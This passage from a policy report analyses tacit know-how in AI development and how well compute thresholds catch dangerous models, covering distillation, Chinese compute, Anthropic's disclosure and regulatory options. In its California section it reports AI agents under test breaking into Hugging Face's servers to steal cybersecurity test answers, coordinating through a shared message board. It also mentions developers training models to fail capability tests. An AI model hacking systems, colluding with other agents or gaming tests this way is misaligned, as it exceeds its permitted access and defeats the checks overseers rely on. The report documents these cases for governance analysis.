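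Even a detailed design saved later nuclear weapons programmes less time than one might expect. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain took five, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but had no practical design by 1991, largely because it lacked skilled people.

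These timings are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years however good the designers are. Some of the American designers were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress their own judgement. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* also describes a counter-example from the 1960s, when the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but never had to build it, and most of the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe came in building a bomb.

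### How far this applies to AI

A copy of a model's weights (its parameters) is identical to the original, whereas a careful copy of a laser may not work. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without knowing how its developer trained it.

Training code is almost as easy to copy. It specifies thousands of details that a published paper leaves out, so a thief gets all of them without having to know which ones matter. The thief would still need data, chips and people who can adapt the code to both. The code also doesn't contain the knowledge of what to try next, which a rival needs to keep up a year later.

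Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, treat the bodily skill of building and handling equipment as a crucial part of what experimental scientists know. AI researchers need very little of this skill. They also get results quickly because a small training run may take only hours, whereas weapons designers had to wait for rare and expensive tests. An AI team can therefore use trial and error to learn much of a skill it lacks.

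The largest training runs are the exception, because even a rich company can't afford to repeat them often. Someone has to judge whether a method that worked in a small run will still work with a thousand times the compute. This judgement is much like the weapons designers' decision about when to trust a computer program, and it is probably where tacit skill matters most in AI.

### Five indicators and some recent cases

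Nobody can measure tacit skill directly, so outsiders have to infer it from its effects.

| Indicator | What it would show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a result | How hard the know-how is to acquire | Rivals may lack chips, not skill, or may train on the leader's outputs |
| Results after key staff move | How much of the skill those people took with them | New hires need time, and often get more chips as well |
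| Pay and acquisition prices | What informed buyers think the skill is worth | Buyers also pay for customers, or to keep people away from a rival |
| Failed training runs at well-equipped firms | That chips alone are not enough | Companies hide failures, and ambitious ones fail more often |
| Structured management surveys | How well a firm organises its work, whatever its chips | Managers may describe the official procedure instead of what happens |

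The clearest case of a rival matching a secret method is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. The gap for R1 was 130 days, which matches the time since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI had not published its method, so about four months is a reasonable estimate of how long a good team needed to match it, knowing that such a model was possible. Later followers could use the method DeepSeek published, so their speed is much weaker evidence of their skill.

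In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of prominent researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that, more than a year later, Meta's new Muse Wonder scored below a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. OpenAI, which had lost some of those researchers, cut its pretraining loss faster in 2026 than ever before. These results suggest that much of the skill belonged to the organisation rather than to the individuals who moved, though Meta may have needed more time to build a new team.

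Prices are harder to interpret, because buyers can be paying for more than skill. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the labelling company Scale AI, whose chief executive then moved to Meta to run its AI work. But Meta also got a stake in a business with substantial revenue. A month later Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. Cognition then bought the rest of the company, including the product and most of the staff. Google evidently valued a small group of people very highly, but the deal also kept them from OpenAI, which had been trying to buy Windsurf.

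Public failures at well-equipped firms are informative. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model, in April 2025, then postponed its release, reportedly because engineers struggled to improve it enough. OpenAI had plenty of chips during its two-year lull in pretraining, yet its work on reasoning models kept it among the leading developers throughout. A failure in one part of the process therefore doesn't show that a company is weak overall.

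The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed the standard management survey in a 2007 study of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in America, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned plant managers, asked open questions about 18 practices and scored each one from 1 to 5. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know the firm's financial performance. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive.

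In a version for AI, interviewers might ask what happened the last time a large training run became unstable overnight. A company would score 1 if whoever noticed had to wake a senior researcher, and 5 if it had written limits, an automatic return to an earlier saved version and a review of the cause. The nearest existing work is probably a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers by Google's DORA research programme, which concluded that AI tools amplify the strengths and weaknesses an organisation already has. But respondents described their own teams, which is less reliable than scoring by an independent interviewer.

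For a regulator, the management survey looks like the best of the five, because a small company with few chips can score as well as a large one. It would work less well once companies knew that their legal duties depended on the score.

### China as a test

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. Their estimate is equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%.

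Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than that. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and by Raschka's calculation Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grew because nobody had released a better open model since. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, and the gap on that date was 52 days.

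It is tempting to conclude that Chinese teams are far more skilled. The figures from growth accounting allow a rough check. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 10-fold, effective compute grows 50-fold, and a model that is 93 days behind has about 2.7 times less effective compute than the leader. The efficiency its developer needs, compared with the leader's, is then:

required efficiency = 1 ÷ (share of the leader's training compute × 50^(lag in years))

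| Share of the leader's training compute | 93 days behind | 4 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5.3 times | 3.9 times | 0.8 times |
| 20% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 0.3 times |
| 40% | 0.9 times | 0.7 times | 0.1 times |

The first figure would be a remarkable achievement, but it depends on both headline numbers, neither of which is right for this calculation. If effective compute grows only 15-fold a year, the first figure rises to about 7.

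The 7% compares two sites, whereas the calculation needs the compute behind two models. Horinger is big enough to train a frontier model. At an H100's rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40% of that achieved in practice, it would perform in 90 days:

81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is well above the American threshold, and more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The chip shortage probably hurts Chinese developers more in how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve.

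Estimates of China's overall AI computing capacity vary widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the electrical capacity of China's data centres at 24 gigawatts, or 43% of America's 56. That count includes data centres with no AI chips, so it overstates China's position.

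Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts their access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100 equivalents this year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is more than 12 times Horinger's capacity and nearly as much as Colossus 2's, although many companies share it. Moonshot could therefore have well over 7% as much compute as the leader, and at 40% it would need no efficiency advantage.

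The lag is just as uncertain. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't train for. If the true lag is nine months, a developer with 7% of the leader's compute would need slightly lower efficiency than the leader. A company may also have reached a score months before it released anything, which adds to the uncertainty.

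Published research helps explain why China can build good models, but not why Moonshot is ahead of Amazon, whose researchers can read the same papers. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Amazon designs AI chips and buys them in vast numbers, so a national shortage of chips can't be the reason either. Amazon may have put fewer people and chips into Ergo than Moonshot put into Kimi. If not, Moonshot probably has a better team or learned more from stronger models.

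### Distillation as a way to acquire know-how

Distillation lets a follower obtain the results of a skill without learning the skill. A developer that wants its model to fix software, for example, might collect 100,000 bugs and have a stronger model try to fix each one. It would keep the fixes that pass an automatic test and train its own model on the steps that led to them. The stronger model's developer put a lot of work into making those steps good, such as teaching the model when to check a result and when to abandon an approach. The follower's model picks up these habits, but its engineers don't find out which tasks, rewards and failed experiments produced them.

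Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a July model with further post-training. Moonshot therefore made this latest gain during post-training, the stage where distillation is most useful. The gain is consistent with heavy distillation, but also with good reinforcement learning.

Reuters looked for more direct evidence in over 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), these documents show Chinese organisations training on the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset the limits on chips. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government has an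 interest in blaming copying instead of weak export controls.

Foreign chips and distillation together probably explain most of why China's models are better than one would expect from its own hardware. Skill is still necessary, because few companies could train a model with 3 trillion parameters, as Moonshot has. But none of this evidence shows that Chinese teams are more efficient than the best American ones.

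The next year should provide a better test. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the American government and AI companies moved in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time. If Chinese models still keep pace, the case for home-grown skill will be much stronger. If they fall back, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most.

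### When AI systems have the skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and that people therefore cannot pass on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. AI systems that do research weaken that inference. If a model learns to judge which experiments are worth running, its developer may be unable to put that judgement into words, but it is stored in the weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it in full.

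Anthropic's figures suggest that this has begun. The company reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September 2026. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The code figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because writing code is the part of the job that engineers can most easily put into words, and they still decide what to ask for. The research figure is more relevant, because leading research requires choices that no instruction covers. But it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still led about three-quarters of the work.

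Handing work to AI also produces written records. A researcher who stops an unpromising experiment may never write down why, but an AI agent typically leaves a log of each action and its result. A company can search those logs or train its next model on them. It could then keep much of what a departing researcher knew, if the researcher had worked through such agents.

Skill also spreads further once a model has it. A weapons laboratory needed years to train one designer, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model as soon as it has the chips. Anyone who steals the weights gets a research assistant as well as a product. Customers can rent some of the skill legally, so a small team training a model well below every compute threshold can now get engineering help that it could never have recruited. Only the leading companies have the most advanced assistance while their best models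 remain unreleased.

People may lose skills as models take over their work, because skills decay without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented if perhaps two generations passed without anyone designing or making one. A company whose engineers rarely write code could face a milder version of this if it suddenly had to stop using its own model, for example after a security breach. Its staff might need months to relearn the work.

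Staff moves and pay will become less useful to outsiders assessing a developer as models do more of the research. How well the developer protects its weights and research logs will matter more, because those weights and logs will hold a growing share of its skill.

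## Scoring a compute threshold against real models

A regulator can check how well a compute threshold works without measuring anyone's know-how. The threshold sorts models into those that need attention and those that don't. It can miss a model that has a dangerous ability or flag one that lacks it. The regulator can score the threshold by counting both kinds of error on real models.

### The procedure

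1. Fix the capability of concern. It has to be something testers can measure, such as breaking into a small company network without help in at least half of attempts. They should also fix how many tokens and attempts each model gets, since the results depend on both.
2. List the models that have the ability and those that don't.
3. Estimate each model's training compute, with an error range.
4. Count the capable models below the threshold (misses) and the other models above it (false alarms).

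The list in step 2 is easy to get wrong because nobody keeps a full record of smaller models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for a notable model. A list of well-known models will leave out many models that the threshold might miss. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. That makes sense for counting large training runs, but a list for scoring should separate them, since R1 can do things V3 can't.

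The six invented models below show why step 3 needs error ranges. Each estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2 of the true value.

| Model | Has the ability? | Estimated training compute | Chance it is above 10²⁶ | Chance it is above 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4 × 10²⁶ | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| B | Yes | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 72% | Nearly 100% |
| C | Yes | 8 × 10²⁵ | 37% | Nearly 100% |
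| D | Yes | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1% | 84% |
| E | No | 2 × 10²⁶ | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| F | No | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 94% |

Adding up the chances gives 1.9 expected misses and 0.9 expected false alarms for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 0.2 misses and 1.9 false alarms for 10²⁵ FLOP. Lowering the threshold therefore removes about 1.8 misses and adds about 1.1 false alarms. This is an improvement unless a false alarm is at least 1.7 times as bad as a miss. That is hard to believe if a false alarm means some unnecessary testing and a miss means that nobody supervises a dangerous model.

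Regulators mostly have to trust the compute figures that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that neither the EU nor the revoked American executive order set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The best real test so far is Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). These models include some that advanced the frontier, and some used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

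*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes a later clarification that the figure includes post-training. Without that clarification, readers could have suspected that extensive reinforcement learning had pushed the real totals over the threshold.

McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information hurts Anthropic competitively, which makes it more believable. But it also makes Anthropic look good, since the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. McCandlish didn't say which models were below 10²⁶ FLOP or give a total for any of them, and since the claim covers only "most" models, the strongest could be above that threshold.

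In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who has published several estimates of this kind, guesses which models McCandlish meant:

| Claude models | Nesov's guess | Result with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 | Probably below | Probably missed |
| Opus 5.0 | Possibly below | Uncertain |
| Opus 5.5 | Probably above | Probably caught |
| Fable and Mythos | Likely above | Probably caught |

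Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters (those that work on each token) and 120 training tokens for each one. The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each. The six-operations rule gives:

old guess: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

new guess: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

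A careful outsider's estimate fell by a factor of 4, which moved the models from above the threshold to below it. The new figure can't confirm McCandlish's statement, because Nesov chose the assumptions to fit that statement. But the size of the revision suggests that a factor-of-2 error range is too narrow for closed models.

Part of Nesov's revision is about numerical precision. Nesov now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, and older chips do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit ones. The state laws count operations regardless of precision, so if two developers used the same chips for the same time, one with 16-bit numbers and the other with 8-bit, the first would report about half as much compute.

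A threshold's score depends heavily on the capability of concern. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP missed more than half of the Claude models released in 2026 if all of them had the capability, but it may have missed none if only Fable and Mythos had it.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under California's law, because it needs only one model above the threshold to qualify. But a frontier developer must publish transparency reports only for its frontier models, so Anthropic could release a smaller Opus model without one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the EU would count Mythos 5's compute toward Opus 4.8's total, but California would not.

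### Why California didn't require a report on the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

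凤凰网 relays McCandlish's view that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone. But San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* reported that lawmakers had weakened the law so that developers must report hacking only if it causes physical harm. Stealing test answers would not normally meet that condition, however large the model was. If the harm condition was the obstacle, a lower compute threshold would not have made the hack reportable.

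GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that OpenAI did notify the European authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the EU's rules covered this incident but may not cover future ones. The EU's rules don't settle what happened in California, because the EU has a lower compute threshold and a different definition of a serious incident. Knowing the training compute of the models involved would help, because if it was above 10²⁶ FLOP, California's compute threshold can't have been the reason.

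California's Government Operations Agency published the state's official review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its recommendations, which include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. Wider reporting would make sense under either explanation of the July hack. Standards for all companies would make the 10²⁶ threshold matter less.

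*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that California's attorney general used older laws to sue OpenAI over the hack in November, for unfair competition and public nuisance. A legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". So an incident that SB 53 doesn't cover can still lead to a lawsuit, but only after the damage is done, and with an uncertain result.

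The California Department of Technology separately reviews the law's definitions each year. For the first review, its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says it will read only comments received before 1 June 2026, which was before the hack and six months before McCandlish's disclosure. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. The criteria don't include how many dangerous models the definition misses, although the stated aim is to cover models at the frontier.

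Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the law's scope directly, but the department's recommendations replaced that power, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

### How quickly an ability falls below a threshold

A score describes a threshold on one date. To estimate how it will change, one can use an erosion formula:

C(t) = C(0) ÷ g^t

C(0) is the training compute of the first model with the ability, g is the factor by which the compute it needs falls each year, and C(t) is the compute it needs after t years. The time until it falls to a threshold L is:

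t = log(C(0) ÷ L) ÷ log(g)

The table uses three of the yearly rates from the growth-accounting studies: a cautious one, Epoch's best guess, and the fastest estimate for catching up.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 5.7 months |
| 60-fold | 6.7 months | 3.2 months |

If the first model used only a quarter of the compute that outsiders estimated, each of these times is shorter by about 15 months at a 3-fold rate, 7 months at a 10-fold rate and 4 months at a 60-fold rate. Nesov's error about the Opus 4 models was this large. Under the old guess, the compute needed to match their abilities would have stayed above 10²⁶ FLOP for up to another year. Under the new guess, it was already below that threshold when Anthropic released the models.

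The formula also assumes that g stays constant. At a 10-fold rate, it implies that in 26 years a single operation will be enough to train today's frontier model, which is absurd. Scale dependence should slow the fall in required compute as the amount gets smaller, and some abilities may need a model of a minimum size. The first fall can also be unusually fast, as it was after Grok 3, and g differs between abilities.

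C(t) also describes a developer with the best methods that anyone in its position could use. A developer that can't hire experienced people or learn from a stronger model may need much more compute. One that lets the finished model reason for longer or make repeated attempts could need less than the formula predicts. In practice, the compute needed will also fall in steps, because it drops only when somebody trains a more efficient model.

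Some worrying abilities are already far below the thresholds. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point to a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers in June 2026. It showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one device to the next) that changes its strategy as it spreads. Suppose such a model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens:

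6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's. The worm was a research demonstration, so it shows what such models can do but not how often people use them this way. But a regulator that chose worms as the capability of concern would have to count any such model as a miss in all four jurisdictions.

### What each rule catches

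The table below lists the sources of capability from the earlier sections. A rule catches a source if it counts all of that source towards the compute total. A rule partly catches a source if it leaves some or all of that source out of the total, but the European Commission could still designate the resulting model.

| Source of capability | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
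| More compute for pretraining | Caught | Caught |
| More compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Caught | Caught |
| Compute used to write synthetic training text | Caught | Missed, on a plain reading |
| Distillation from the developer's own larger model | Caught | Missed |
| Distillation from a rival's model | Partly caught, as the rival's compute is rarely known | Missed |
| Better model design and training methods | Partly caught | Missed |
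| Better selection of training data | Partly caught | Missed |
| Tasks and answers written by paid experts | Partly caught | Missed |
| Improvements to another company's open model | Partly caught, normally only above a third of the original compute | Missed |
| More computation at the time of use | Partly caught | Missed |
| Skill of the team and lessons from past experiments | Partly caught, if they show in test results | Missed |

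"Partly caught" overstates the EU's coverage, because the Commission can designate only models that match the capabilities or impact of frontier models. The worm-capable model above would probably not qualify.

Know-how reduces the compute a capable model needs, so a compute threshold tends to miss the developers with the best methods. McCandlish's statement fits this pattern. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June, and McCandlish expects it would cover more models from Anthropic than from most other developers.

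### When too many models cross the line

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year as developers buy more computing. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would follow, in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 |
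|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 | $30 billion |
| Median | About 30 | 235 | $200 billion |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 | $1 trillion |

Epoch first estimated the size of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then assigned the other models smaller amounts of compute, following roughly the pattern seen since 2010, and counted how many exceeded the threshold. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%.

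The projections leave out models that developers never announce, and they count all versions made from one training run as a single model. A law that treats each version separately would cover more models. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the projections may be too high, because they start from outsiders' estimates of compute, which were too high for Anthropic's models. If outsiders also overestimated the compute used for other companies' models, fewer models have crossed 10²⁶ FLOP than Epoch expected. So far there is evidence of such overestimates only for Anthropic.

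Whether the extra models are false alarms again depends on the capability of concern. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it becomes almost 100 times bigger in three years. A model that just crosses a threshold set at the frontier three years earlier then uses only about 1% as much compute as the largest model. In the median scenario, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. If the law is meant for frontier models, most of the 235 are false alarms.

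Suppose instead that the law targets a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, and that a model first shows it at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. By 2030, developers will have better methods, so most general models trained with that much compute will probably have the ability too, unless their developers remove it. Flagging these models would be correct, but the regulator would have to work out how to handle so many.

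California anticipated the growing numbers by providing for a yearly review of its definitions, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents as a response to the risk that the law will gradually cover more developers than intended. The states' revenue test and EU providers' right to contest their classification also reduce the effect of this growth.

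Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review the figure regularly. A higher threshold would flag fewer ordinary models but miss more dangerous ones. If the threshold stays fixed, both errors become more common over time, because efficient developers achieve dangerous abilities with less compute and rich developers use more compute on ordinary models.

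### Compute still limits who can lead

Defenders of compute thresholds can concede these misses and still argue that the strongest models need a lot of compute. McCandlish agrees that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the methods Anthropic has found since then have a compute multiplier of 3, another model as good as Fable 5.0 would still need 10²⁶ FLOP, and one as good as the newer Fable 5.2 would need more. He expects Anthropic's next larger model to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These are guesses, but they suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP still catches the leading models.

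A company with a modest final run can also have a large research programme. In the earlier example of a company's R&D budget, the final run made up 18% of all operations. At that share, a company that trained an Opus model with 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Officials could find such a company through its chips and electricity use even if none of its models crossed the threshold.

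This defence works less well for an international agreement meant to stop dangerous models from spreading. backslashN describes one proposal, Plan A, which would make new training methods public on the reasoning that inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concludes that covert projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need.

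The erosion formula gives a rough estimate of how long a dangerous ability requires more compute than the threshold. If the ability first appears in a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the compute needed for it falls below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold after about 2.5 years if it declines 3-fold a year, 14 months if 10-fold and 8 months if 60-fold. Until then, only a few developers can build such a model, and all of them are above the threshold.

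## Choosing what to add to a compute threshold

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so lawmakers who rely on that threshold may want something more. They could lower it, put another trigger beside it, or ask developers about their know-how directly. The options catch different things and burden different companies:

| Option | Know-how it would catch | Evidence it needs | How a developer could game it | Who bears the burden |
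|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Savings in compute no larger than the cut in the threshold | Compute totals | Leave some operations out of the count | Everyone above the new line |
| Definition that moves with the frontier | Depends on whether it follows compute or ability | Regular comparisons with the best models | Lobby over each update | Developers near the line, who can't be sure of their status |
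| Size of the developer | All of it, at large companies | Company accounts | Relabel costs, or move research to a partner | Large companies, even those with weak models |
| Tested capability | Whatever shows up in the tests | Tests with full effort and enough attempts | Train the model to fail | Everyone who must test, and small developers most |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Model design and data work | Loss on a shared, hidden text | Raise the loss without weakening the model | Developers with the best pretraining |
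| Report of compute efficiency | Methods and data | Old and new methods compared at a fixed size | Choose a weak baseline or convenient tests | Large developers, with little extra work |
| Report of AI's share of research | How the company produces new know-how | Logs of research work | Reclassify the work | Large developers |
| Limit on algorithmic research | New methods, before anyone uses them | Logs, interviews and inspections | Hide the research or move it abroad | The whole field |

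### A lower threshold for large developers

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal rules for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if their developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. According to Quartz (2026), these developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator and protect their weights and training infrastructure. Penalties would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

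David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is far too low. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes an earlier post in which he predicted that a bill Anthropic had drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

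Without a size test, Sacks would have a strong case. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, which many start-ups can raise. But a start-up that can afford one such run is far below the size test in Anthropic's published proposal, which is $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, so the proposal would not cover it. This answers Sacks only if Congress keeps the size test in the final law. The 100-fold gap is misleading because it compares the threshold with the largest runs. Most of Anthropic's own models from 2026 exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by less than a factor of ten.

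Sacks's argument is stronger for the long run, because the dollar amounts are fixed and AI revenue is growing quickly. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that triples every year would pass $500 million in about 18 months. Lawmakers could raise the amounts as the market grows.

The research-spending test is better than the revenue test in the state laws, which imposes only basic duties on a company with rich investors and no product. But it would still exempt small, skilled companies. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on research compute in the years with available figures. A company of that size could train a model well above 10²⁵ FLOP and have no duties unless its revenue passed $500 million.

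### A definition that moves

Any fixed threshold goes out of date, and the Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the current ones. It wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult companies, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would instead use the states' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

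LawAI, a legal research group, told California's working group on frontier AI that a threshold could turn out to cover too much, too little or both. It also warned that lawmakers would probably leave out a way to update the threshold unless someone pushed for one. The law California later passed includes a yearly review, but that review is only advisory.

It is harder to decide what the definition should follow. If it follows the largest training runs, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should rise about 5-fold a year, reaching 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. If it follows the compute needed for one dangerous ability, the threshold should fall over the same two years, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a rate of 3-fold a year or 10²⁴ FLOP at 10-fold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of at least 200.

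The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition that tracks the risks and keeps the category small. Those aims conflict once many developers can build models with a dangerous ability. A law could avoid the conflict by keeping two lists, one of frontier models, whose abilities nobody has studied before, and one of abilities that call for safeguards in any model. Developers covered only by the second list need not have the full set of duties. For example, a developer whose model can help with a pathogen might only have to safeguard against that use.

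### Covering the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that laws on frontier AI cover large developers. Debate about AI law is usually over whether it should cover models or the ways people use them.

Regulating companies rather than individual models suits know-how well. A company's research staff, failed experiments and unreleased models don't belong to any one product, and final training runs account for only a tenth to a quarter of spending on research compute. A regulator with authority over the company can ask about all of this, however little compute was used to train the latest model.

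But the trigger depends on accounting definitions. In 2024 Anthropic had revenue of $386 million, so under its own proposal its research spending would have decided whether the rules applied. If only half of staff costs count as research, it spent about $0.2 billion. If all staff costs and half of compute count, it spent about $1.6 billion. The staff figure is an assumption, but these estimates fall well on either side of the $1 billion threshold. By 2025 even the narrow definition gives just over $1 billion, so the uncertainty matters most for companies whose spending is still growing towards the threshold. A law would have to specify whether rented chips, share-based pay and data from outside experts count as research, and which company's spending it is when two develop a model together.

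Most objections to entity-based rules arise because a company's size measures its money rather than its capability. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, although its best open model was about six months behind the frontier at release, while a ten-person company that distils a dangerous model from a stronger one would not. These rules are therefore a good way to identify the companies that create frontier know-how, but a poor way to track that know-how once it spreads.

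### Triggers based on tested capability

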